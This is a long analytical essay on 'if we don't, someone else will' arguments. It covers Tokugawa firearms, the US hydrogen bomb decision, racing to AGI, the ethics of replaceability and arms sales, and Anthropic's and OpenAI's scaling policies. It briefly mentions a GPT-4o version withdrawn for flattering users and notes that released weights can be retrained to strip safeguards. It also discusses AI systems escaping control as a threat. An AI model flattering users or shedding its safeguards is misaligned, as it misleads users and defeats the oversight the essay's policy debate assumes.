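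The story is mostly wrong. Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians have been arguing against it since the 1980s, but English-language writers on gun control have kept repeating it. A decree of 1588 did order farmers to hand over their guns, along with their swords, spears and bows. But in practice, officials mostly cared about who could carry a sword, because swords marked the warrior class. Farmers kept guns for hunting and for shooting the boar and deer that ate their crops.

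Local records are hard to reconcile with Perrin's account. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, the number of guns farmers had rose from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641, although Perrin thought guns disappeared between those years. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, farmers had more than 1,000 guns and warriors only 200. Enomoto also cites a rebuttal by a historian outside Japan, Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009).

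After a last large rebellion in 1637 and 1638, Japan had more than two centuries with very little war, and its rulers kept foreign contacts to a minimum, so they had little reason to develop better guns. Japan is therefore a fair example of a society where a well-known weapon hardly improved for a very long time, though a poor one of a society that gave up a weapon. Advocates of restraint should still use the example with care, because the lack of progress depended on the lack of rivals. Japan began to rearm in earnest after American warships arrived in 1853.

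### Which parts of AI nobody can take back

When Dally told senators that the AI genie was out of the bottle, he was talking about algorithms and software, the parts of AI that spread most easily. A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Some companies keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model over the internet. These companies can withdraw the model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much.

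Other companies publish the weights, and anyone can then download, copy and alter them. Even a limited release can have the same result. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but it could not delete copies on private machines. People with a model's weights can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, usually for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

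The irreversibility argument is correct about published and stolen weights, but that is a reason for restraint before publication. Waiting delays the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies, but a developer that finds nothing wrong after six months can still publish. If it publishes first and then discovers a serious danger, it cannot take the model back. Tests at release may also understate the danger, because users can later make the same weights more capable by connecting them to other software.

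The knowledge that large models work is just as permanent, and each impressive new system adds to it. Even a company that publishes no weights or methods shows its competitors that a new ability is achievable, much as the first atomic explosions showed other governments that a bomb could be built.

It is harder to judge whether the knowledge of how to train such models could be lost. Published papers explain the basic methods, but companies keep many details secret, and experience of what goes wrong in a very large training run probably matters too. That experience might fade during a long pause, though probably more slowly than a bomb designer's judgment, because code is a fuller record of the work than a blueprint is, and AI systems can now write and explain a good deal of code.

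Governments have the most room to act on the industry, because a frontier system needs chips, electricity and experienced staff. Few factories can make the chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Leach cites 2023 research that found nearly every AI start-up and laboratory depended on large technology companies, with Microsoft, Amazon and Google supplying the computing power. Leach also cites figures showing that the planned power demand of data centres under construction in North America rose from 2,688 megawatts at the end of 2022 to 5,341 a year later. Projects of this size need permits and power lines, which governments can refuse. But limits on new construction would leave existing chips in place, so a real pause would also need rules on how companies use those chips and some way to monitor that use.

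Such limits become less effective over time because better chips and training methods keep reducing the cost of reaching a given level of ability. Suppose that a system costs a billion dollars to train today and that the cost falls by two thirds every year. After five years it would cost about four million dollars, which thousands of organisations could afford. A law that applied only to billion-dollar projects would no longer prevent anyone from building today's system. Nor would it stop the most advanced systems from improving, because a budget just under the limit would buy a more capable system each year. To keep a given ability rare, governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitor more and more people.

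Published weights make restraint harder, since a small group can start from an existing model and skip most of the original expense. But costs fall largely because the AI industry pays for research and new chips, so a pause that reduced this spending would also slow the fall. Limits on chips and power could therefore delay systems more capable than today's, perhaps by years, but they are much less likely to keep existing abilities from most people permanently.

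## "If we don't, they will": the argument from a rival state

A government can refuse permits for data centres in its own country but not in a rival's. The competitor argument rests on the worry that if the rival keeps building, restraint at home may change which country leads without making either safer. Most objections to inevitability do not refute this argument, because someone can believe that nothing forces the world to build a technology and still think one particular government is determined to have it.

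To test the argument on real cases, it helps to divide its premises more finely, into five:

1. The rival can build the technology.
2. It would do so whatever we do.
3. Building it too, or first, would leave us better off than leaving it to the rival.
4. No agreement or other defence would protect us as well.
5. The dangers of racing are smaller than the dangers of losing.
6. So we must build it.

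Someone making this argument can easily treat evidence that a rival can build a weapon as evidence that it will, or describe how terrible losing the race would be without asking what racing would be like.

### The decision on the hydrogen bomb

The American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb is a good test, because scientists and officials argued in writing about nearly all of these premises within about three months, and many of the documents are now public.

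The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Teller, Senator Brien McMahon and several others wanted to respond with a crash programme to build "the Super", a bomb that would use an atomic explosion to ignite a far larger one in a form of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers what to do.

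J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war, chaired these advisers. The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight members at the meeting supported making that effort. They objected that the Super's power had no upper limit, so that using it would mean killing civilians on an enormous scale. They were not against arming in general, since the same report recommended making more nuclear material and more atomic bombs for battlefield use.

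The eight disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on the Soviet response. Six, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment and hoped it would set an example. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in a pledge. They thought that even without inspectors, American instruments would very probably detect a test by another power.

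The commission's five members split three to two. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, their chairman, Lilienthal (1949), told President Truman that he and two colleagues opposed developing the weapon at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international controls and to build the bomb if that failed. According to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff were sure that the Soviets would pursue the weapon and wanted the United States to have it first. They also warned that Moscow might see American restraint as weakness.

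On 31 January 1950, Truman announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission to "continue" its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The wording made the decision sound smaller than it was. Acting Secretary of Defense Foster later recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that Truman's letter to Lilienthal that day also ordered work on the means of delivering the bomb. According to The New York Review of Books, a further secret order in early March called for an all-out effort.

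Officially, the first step was only to find out whether the weapon was feasible. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of American strategy that Truman ordered at the same time, quotes an earlier paper on the question of whether a programme to determine feasibility would prejudge the larger decisions. It largely did, because the United States could not find out whether the bomb was possible without building one. The advisers had already explained that only a full test could show whether a design worked.

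### What the Soviets could do, and what they would have done

According to a common account of the final meeting, Truman asked his advisers whether the Soviets could build the bomb, and went ahead when they said yes. They had good grounds for that answer. The commission's memorandum said that the Soviets knew the ideas and could probably develop a bomb in about the time the Americans would need. Oppenheimer's majority thought it by no means certain that the Soviets would have one within a decade, but they had one in six years.

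Governments have other reasons to be careful about dismissing a rival's ability. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that most American atomic scientists had expected the Soviets to need four or five years to make an atomic bomb. The estimate was right, but nearly everyone in Washington was still astonished when the Soviets succeeded. York also wrote a book about the hydrogen bomb decision, *The Advisors* (1976).

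Truman asked what the Soviets could do, but the competitor argument also depends on what they would have done if the Americans had held back. The Joint Chiefs were probably right about that. Soviet physicists had been studying hydrogen bombs for several years before Truman's announcement. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his security chief Beria already understood what the weapon could do, and that nothing would have dissuaded them from developing it. He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick or as a sign of stupidity or weakness. York, who wrote in the 1970s with much less evidence from the Soviet side, also concluded that both countries had started high-priority programmes at about the same time.

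The majority's hope of leading by example was therefore probably misplaced, at least while Stalin was alive. The proposal by Fermi and Rabi is harder to dismiss, because it relied on American instruments rather than Soviet goodwill. Stalin might have refused the pledge, or signed it and carried on in secret. But even Dean and Strauss, who were ready to build the bomb, wanted to talk to Moscow first, and Truman went ahead without doing so. A refusal would have been better evidence about Soviet intentions than anything Truman's advisers had.

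There is also some doubt about when the Soviets would have succeeded. Their test of August 1953 got part of its energy from hydrogen fuel, but York puts its yield at a few hundred kilotons, roughly that of the largest purely atomic American bomb. A bomb of several megatons required a new idea. York thinks Soviet scientists learned that a better design existed from the American test of November 1952, which released ten megatons, and that they may have found clues to the design in the fallout. Soviet weapons scientists later denied learning anything useful from the fallout, but they almost certainly knew about the explosion.

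Even if a rival is determined to have the technology eventually, it may get the technology sooner, or in a more dangerous form, because we built it first. This is a general difficulty with the claim that a rival would go ahead whatever we do.

### What the bomb added, and what waiting would have cost

Dean gave the best contemporary case that the United States would be safer with a hydrogen bomb. He told Truman that renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly, which might shake the confidence of America's friends in Western Europe and would have no good effect on the Kremlin. He also argued that if war looked likely, Soviet leaders might wait if they knew one American weapon could obliterate Moscow, and that if war came anyway, the bomb might decide it.

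Oppenheimer's majority replied that building a hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets used theirs, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. This reply disputes two premises, that the new weapon would add much to American strength and that no other defence would do. In support, the commission estimated in a memorandum that by 1956 a hydrogen bomb programme might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy, compared with spending the same effort on atomic bombs. It also noted that an enemy could deliver a very large bomb by ship, which might make the United States more vulnerable to the weapon than the Soviet Union was.

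The premise that no agreement would work was better supported. Talks at the United Nations on controlling atomic energy had reached a stalemate, and the Soviet Union was a closed country. But the case against the Super did not depend on an agreement holding, because the United States could rely on its existing weapons in the meantime and start a programme later if it had to. Henry Smyth, one of the commissioners, told Truman that a decision not to build was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed, and he asked for an early review if new negotiations failed.

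York tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken this advice. He assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint. He also assumed that the United States would have kept improving its atomic bombs and begun a crash programme after the Soviet test of August 1953. By then American scientists would have had better computers and three more years of related research. He described two possible histories, the one he thought most probable and the worst one he thought plausible. A "superbomb" here is a bomb in which a small atomic explosion sets off a hydrogen explosion of almost any size.

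| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American superbomb test | November 1952 | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | Between September 1955 and April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the two countries would have tested superbombs within a few months of each other. York argues that this gap would hardly have mattered, because it usually takes years to get from a first test to a large number of usable weapons, and the Americans had more capacity to produce them. They would also have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb by late 1952, for the few targets that seemed to need one. So waiting carried little risk, and it might have led both countries to put off the superbomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than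 their predecessors, could agree to limit it. York thought the chance of this was much less than even, but worth the risk.

His dates for the American programme are informed guesses. The worst case is more useful than the other because York accepts nearly everything the Joint Chiefs claimed about Soviet intentions and still finds no Soviet monopoly of any length. Its weakness is that York measures security mostly in weapons. Dean also worried about frightened voters and nervous allies, and American alarm when the Soviets launched the first satellite in 1957 suggests that a Soviet superbomb a few months ahead of the American one would have done real political damage.

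### A break-even test

Some invented numbers show how much depends on each premise. Suppose that we value the possible outcomes as follows, with negative numbers for bad ones:

| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| We build | −30 | +20 |
| We hold back | −60 | 0 |

These values favour the competitor argument, since the worst outcome is that only the rival has the technology and the best is that only we do. Suppose also that if we build, the rival is 95 per cent likely to build too. Building then gives us a 95 per cent chance of −30 and a 5 per cent chance of +20, which averages −27.5.

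If we hold back, the average is −60 times the probability that the rival goes ahead alone. The two choices are equally good when that probability is 27.5/60, or about 0.46. Below that, holding back is better.

If the rival would build whatever we do, the probability that it builds stays at 0.95, holding back averages −57, and we should clearly build. If our restraint would bring that probability down to 0.3, holding back averages −18, and we should clearly hold back. With these values, the choice depends on whether the rival would build whatever we do, so two advisers could agree completely about how bad a rival's monopoly and a race would be and still give opposite advice because they disagree about how the rival would respond.

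It is also the premise that governments find hardest to check. Spies and satellites can show what a rival is doing while we are building, but not what it would do if we stopped, which even its leaders may not know.

The break-even point moves if the values change. York's reconstruction suggests that a country with a strong existing arsenal could catch up before a rival's lead did much harm. If so, we could reasonably put the rival's monopoly at −35 and leave the other values as they are. Holding back is then the better choice unless the rival is more than about 79 per cent likely to go ahead alone. Someone who expected the rival to use a short monopoly to conquer us might put it at −200, which lowers the break-even point to about 14 per cent. People who make the competitor argument therefore have good reason to talk about how permanent a defeat would be, because if we could never recover,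 even a small chance that the rival goes ahead is enough to make holding back the worse choice.

### Superiority and security

The premise that racing is less dangerous than losing is most plausible when defeat would be permanent. A conquered country may never recover, whereas a careful government can hope to reduce accidents in its own laboratories. Also, if the rival is already racing, many of the dangers of a race exist whether we join or not.

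Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, accepts the reasons for seeking a technological lead but denies that a lead is the same as security. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, he argues that a strong military can deter attacks but not accidents. Complex new technologies interact in ways that nobody planned, and he expects the American military to lose control of some of what it builds. He also thinks that keeping a human "in the loop" to approve a system's actions helps little, and will help less over time.

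Rivals add to the risk because they nearly always acquire a new technology soon after another country invents it. Danzig expects many of them to care less about safety than the United States does and to spend less on it. A pathogen or an AI system that escapes one country's control can harm all the others, so a technology that the United States develops first could eventually cause an accident abroad that harms Americans.

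On this view, the +20 for having the technology alone does not last, because the rival soon copies it and both countries end up at −30. The outcome may be even worse than that, since governments that believe they are in a race may skimp on testing. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) warns of this in the case of military AI.

Danzig wants the United States to design systems that fail less badly, plan for accidents, and work with its opponents on shared controls and accident reporting, but he does not conclude that it should give up its lead. He also says that nobody can reliably estimate the risks of losing control. Without such an estimate, nobody can be sure whether racing is safer than losing the race.

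### Racing to artificial general intelligence

The competitor argument now appears most often in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". An essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz says the "single greatest risk of AI" is that China might achieve global dominance in the field. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 says "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

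*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes all three and reconstructs the reasoning behind them before criticising it. On this reasoning, AGI is feasible soon, and a country that controls it could dominate competitors that don't. A country's security therefore depends on who gets AGI first, and some other country is racing for it or will be.

They add three arguments for racing. AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so it is better to have it sooner. Alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to act as their designers intend, may need advanced systems to study and to help with the work. And if AI systems begin to improve AI, a small lead could quickly become a large one.

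Aschenbrenner also argues for racing on safety grounds. If the United States is well ahead, it can give up part of its lead to do alignment work when the danger is greatest. A country that is only just ahead would have to choose between that work and staying in front. This is a strong argument for having a lead, provided that the leader does eventually slow down.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that it would. They note that the Trump administration talks of global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment. They also think Aschenbrenner takes for granted that the United States could reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without China attacking first. The United States would then have to intimidate the Chinese government into accepting American safety rules, or overthrow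 it without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly on such a system might also empower a dictator in the United States.

Their "triple risk" is that the United States could lose the race, start a war, or lose control of the AI itself. The risk of war is a problem for supporters of racing because it follows from their own premise. If the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest, a country that saw itself falling behind would have a strong motive to attack before it was too late. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), which Rendall and colleagues cite on this danger, calls such a race self-defeating. Rendall and colleagues are unsure that it would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed country over its data centres. But if they came to believe that superintelligence would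 give a rival a decisive advantage, they might take risks like those of the Cuban missile crisis.

Supporters of racing could answer that winning would not bring complete dominance and so would not provoke an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this quite possible. A rival that is only slightly behind may be able to defend itself, and AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. But if a lead in AI is that fragile, coming second is much less frightening, so there is less reason to race.

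The claim that faster development helps alignment research is partly right, since a method that works on a weak system may fail on a strong one. However, much of this research tests systems for danger, which is of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Even perfect alignment would leave other dangers, because a government could use an obedient AGI to oppress people, which technical research cannot prevent.

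It is harder to say what a country should do instead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states threaten to sabotage any project that is close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but could escalate into military conflict, especially if projects became secure enough that only missiles could stop them. They prefer agreements with verification. Rendall and colleagues point out that some useful steps do not need an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could share alignment methods in the same way, since no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI.

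*Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. The paper calls such certainty unrealistic, because a country that races helps persuade its rival to race, and a country that holds back can use threats or offers to influence the rival's choice. It illustrates its case with four payoff tables, adjusted step by step to include the dangers of racing and the benefits of cooperation. In all four, the country that holds back while its rival races gets the lowest score. Anyone who accepts those scores and is sure that the rival will race should therefore race too.

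The conclusion changes if a race would be worse than a rival's monopoly. If nobody can control the AI, it hardly matters which country built it. If we put a race at −70 in the break-even example and keep the rival's monopoly at −60, building averages −65.5, and holding back is better even if the rival is certain to go ahead.

But a rival that builds AGI alone could also lose control of it, so its monopoly carries much of the danger that makes a race so bad. The case for holding back against a determined rival therefore depends on how much danger we would add by joining the race. We could add a great deal if the rival would otherwise feel safe from us and slow down, but much less if it would be just as reckless without competition.

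## "If I don't, someone else will": individuals and companies

The replacement argument assumes that someone else would do the work just as well and just as soon. This can be easier to support for an individual or a company than for a state, because a chemist who turns down a job, or a dealer who turns down an order, often knows that others are waiting to take it, while a government has to guess what one or two rival states will do. But the individual or company usually has a weaker reason to go ahead. A state can say that it would be in danger without the weapon, whereas the chemist stands to lose a salary and is mainly offering the excuse that the harm would be the same without him.

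### George and the weapons laboratory

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the English philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, who cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the post would go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal.

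Utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most wellbeing overall, implies that George should accept the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams complained that the theory makes this answer obvious, when even someone who ends up agreeing with it ought to find the decision hard. The theory also makes George as responsible for what the zealous chemist would do if George refused as for what George would do himself, whereas Williams thought each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George would also have to set aside one of his deepest convictions merely because of what somebody else was planning, which Williams considered an attack on George's integrity.

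This objection is about complicity, meaning knowingly taking part in a wrong, and it does not depend on whether the participant changed the outcome. If a gang has a spare getaway driver, the man who drives the car is still one of the robbers. Under English and American criminal law, an accomplice cannot escape conviction by showing that the crime would have gone ahead without him.

Williams thought such objections could be outweighed. In another of his cases, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but offers to release nineteen if Jim, a visitor, will shoot one himself. Williams thought Jim probably should. If George could prevent thousands of deaths by slowing the research, the case for taking the job would be much stronger than in the original story.

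Jonathan Glover gave outcomes more weight in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He thought that someone who refuses to take part, knowing that others will suffer more as a result, may care too much about his own virtue. But he also thought people are too quick to excuse themselves by saying that their part makes no difference. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people and each eat one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl. No villager would notice one missing bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each person's share of a harm counts, however tiny it is.

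The bean example answers the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter, which any one of several thousand employees on a large project might make. It doesn't answer the argument George's colleague makes, because if another bandit is waiting to take the bean, the villager loses it anyway. Glover replied to that excuse by looking for side effects it leaves out. For example, a refusal may encourage other people to refuse, and a man who takes a job he disapproves of may stop disapproving of it after a few years.

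Whether someone who refuses can be replaced depends on whether others refuse too. In February 2006, two anaesthetists withdrew from an execution in California hours before it was due to start. Medical associations forbid their members to take part in executions, and the state could not find anyone suitable to take over under the terms a judge had set. The state called off the execution and has not carried one out since, though later court rulings and a governor's moratorium have also contributed. If the profession had been divided, the two anaesthetists' withdrawal would probably have made no difference.

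### How much of a job someone else would do

The question came up again when people began to give systematic advice on doing good with a career. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that a person in a harmful but well-paid industry may do less harm than it seems, since somebody else would otherwise have the job, and may do a lot of good by giving the salary away. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity MacAskill co-founded, promoted this reasoning but later qualified it, because employers sometimes leave a post empty if they can't find the right person, their next choice may be worse at the work, and whoever takes the job is no longer available for other work.

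Economics offers a rough estimate of how much of the work others take over. When a worker leaves an industry, wages rise slightly, which attracts other workers but also leads employers to cut some posts. If a 1 per cent rise in wages attracts s per cent more workers and makes employers cut d per cent of posts, newcomers replace a share s/(s + d) of the lost work. For example, if s is 3 and d is 1, they replace three quarters of it.

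If thousands of people could do a job, s is large and anyone who turns it down is almost fully replaced. People with rare skills are replaced much less fully, so the experts whom laboratories compete hardest to hire have the weakest grounds for saying that someone else would do the work. The calculation also assumes that all workers are equally good, so it is a poor guide for someone whose ideas would change a project's direction. Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project in 1944, was one of very few scientists there to refuse on grounds of conscience, and the bomb was still built.

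80,000 Hours also came to advise against seriously harmful jobs even when the calculation seems to favour them. Someone who wants the salary can easily overestimate how replaceable he is, and he may be wrong to think that only consequences matter.

### Selling arms

Arms sales are the usual test case for the replacement argument. A government that sells fighter aircraft to a repressive regime often says that if it refused, another country would get the order and its own workers would lose jobs for nothing.

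This was largely true of South Africa under apartheid for a time. Britain imposed an embargo in 1964, and France took over much of the trade, selling South Africa Mirage fighters, helicopters and submarines. But in 1977 the United Nations Security Council made an arms embargo binding on all members, and France stopped too. South Africa made many weapons itself and smuggled in others, but it struggled to replace its most advanced aircraft. Other sellers could replace Britain much more easily than smugglers and local factories could replace nearly all the sellers.

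The 1964 embargo may have done little to weaken South Africa, but it reduced Britain's part in what the South African government did. If Britain supplies the aircraft for an air raid, it has helped with the raid and profited from the sale, even if France would gladly have supplied them instead. Most people accept this in simpler cases. A shopkeeper who sells a gun to a man who says he is going to shoot his wife has done something terrible, even if the man could have bought one next door.

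Sellers sometimes add that they are more responsible than their competitors, because they can attach conditions to a sale or withhold spare parts later. This can be true, but it gives them no reason to sell unless they are willing to use that influence and lose the customer.

### A careful laboratory among careless ones

Companies that develop dangerous technology often use the version "better us than the less careful", which implies that taking part reduces the danger.

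Suppose a careful laboratory does 10 units of work, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident, while its rivals run a 2 per cent risk on each unit. The careful laboratory's work then causes 0.10 accidents on average. If it leaves and rivals take over 7 of its 10 units, the expected number rises to 0.14. If they take over 5, it stays at 0.10, and if they take over only 4, it falls to 0.08. So even a laboratory twice as safe as its rivals increases the expected number of accidents by taking part if they would have done less than half of its work.

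The break-even share is the careful laboratory's risk divided by its rivals' risk. If the careful laboratory's risk is 0.5 per cent and its rivals' is 2 per cent, the break-even share is 25 per cent. If the careful laboratory has underestimated its own risk, and the real figure is 1.6 per cent, the share rises to 80 per cent. Every company in an industry can believe that it is the careful one, and few can check.

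This sum also treats the rivals' other work as fixed. But a leading laboratory can attract investors and talented people to the field, some of whom go to competitors, and its results show competitors what is possible. It can also set norms that make competitors safer. Suppose rivals do 20 units of their own work, besides any they take over. The table gives the total expected accidents across the industry.

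| | The careful laboratory stays | It leaves and rivals take over 4 units | It leaves and rivals take over 7 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on the rivals' other work | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Its presence adds 3 units to the rivals' work | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Its example cuts the rivals' risk to 1.7 per cent | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

If the laboratory's presence adds 3 units of work at other companies, leaving is better even when rivals would take over 7 of its units. If its example cuts the rivals' risk from 2 to 1.7 per cent, staying is better even when they would take over only 4. Fairly small effects on other companies can therefore matter more than the replacement rate, and they are harder to measure.

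The table assumes that these effects disappear when the laboratory leaves. But a company cannot undo its demonstration that a method works, so the acceleration it causes is a better argument against founding a laboratory than for closing one.

People have founded leading AI companies partly because they thought someone more careful should be in the field. In a 2015 email that later came out in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with several others that year. Some of OpenAI's senior staff left around the end of 2020, partly over disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic. Both groups of founders may have been right about the company they were worried about, but the result was two more companies building frontier AI.

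### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic's chief executive defends the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), saying it was founded on the idea that AI would be less dangerous with Anthropic in the industry than without it. The company would publish safety methods for other companies to use and give the public detailed analyses of the risks. Its practices would put competitive pressure on other companies to match them. He calls this a "race to the top" and denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

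Amodei says the pressure works partly through hiring. When a recruit accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

There is some public evidence that Anthropic has influenced other companies and governments. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require similar frameworks. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without Anthropic. The company had also hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level of ability, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it admits that its tests often left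 it unsure whether a model had reached that level.

Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, though he adds in a footnote that a company that is not in front can still do so to some extent. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues from this footnote that if a company can improve its rivals' conduct from second place, it has less need to lead and to induce everyone else to race. thezvi also considers Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate, and if they are, it would not be enough for other companies to copy them. Whether Anthropic should lead depends partly on how much influence it would lose by falling back. Its success in recruiting does not show how much, because it has mostly competed for recruits as one of the leading companies.

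Anthropic has sometimes accepted a competitive disadvantage. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

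Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Much of Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a six-week delay may hurt a company considerably without much changing when the technology arrives. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knows when the training was originally due to start, so outsiders cannot confirm that there was a delay. Embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access similar to an employee's, might be able to check such claims in future.

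### The pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised to stop training in some circumstances, whatever its competitors did. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, it committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its systems advanced too fast for it to keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer). When Anthropic revised the policy in 2024, it kept what it described as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

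Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which parties cannot get a result they all want unless they act together. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

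Anthropic gave other reasons when it announced the change. It said that governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and that some of the old policy's safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, such as protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers. It says that it could have defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

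An appendix sets out what Anthropic will still do, depending on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay as needed to match them. If one competitor has found a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay.

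These commitments do not require a delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. That situation is quite likely, since Amodei himself says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is also when the old pledge would have hurt the company most.

Anthropic may also defend going ahead with "marginal risk analysis", arguing that its own systems add relatively little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Under the policy, if Anthropic thinks the danger from such systems across the industry is high and relies partly on this argument, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and explain what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and an outside trust that helps oversee the company must both approve. These are useful checks on a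 convenient argument, but they don't settle whether the other risks are unavoidable. If competitors are moving faster because of Anthropic, it is partly responsible for some of the risk it treats as unavoidable.

Critics disagreed about how much the change mattered. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the research group's initial reaction as "rather negative", but stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded all AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. If other companies draw the same conclusion, the change will have weakened the norms that the race to the top was supposed to build.

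Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best, and the later delay shows that this freedom is real. But freedom to pause is less useful to others than a promise. A rival willing to hold back if Anthropic does can plan around a promise, but can only guess how Anthropic will use its discretion. However, a promise that Anthropic expected to break under pressure would have been no better, and this is the best defence of replacing it.

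### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI had adopted a narrower exception in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

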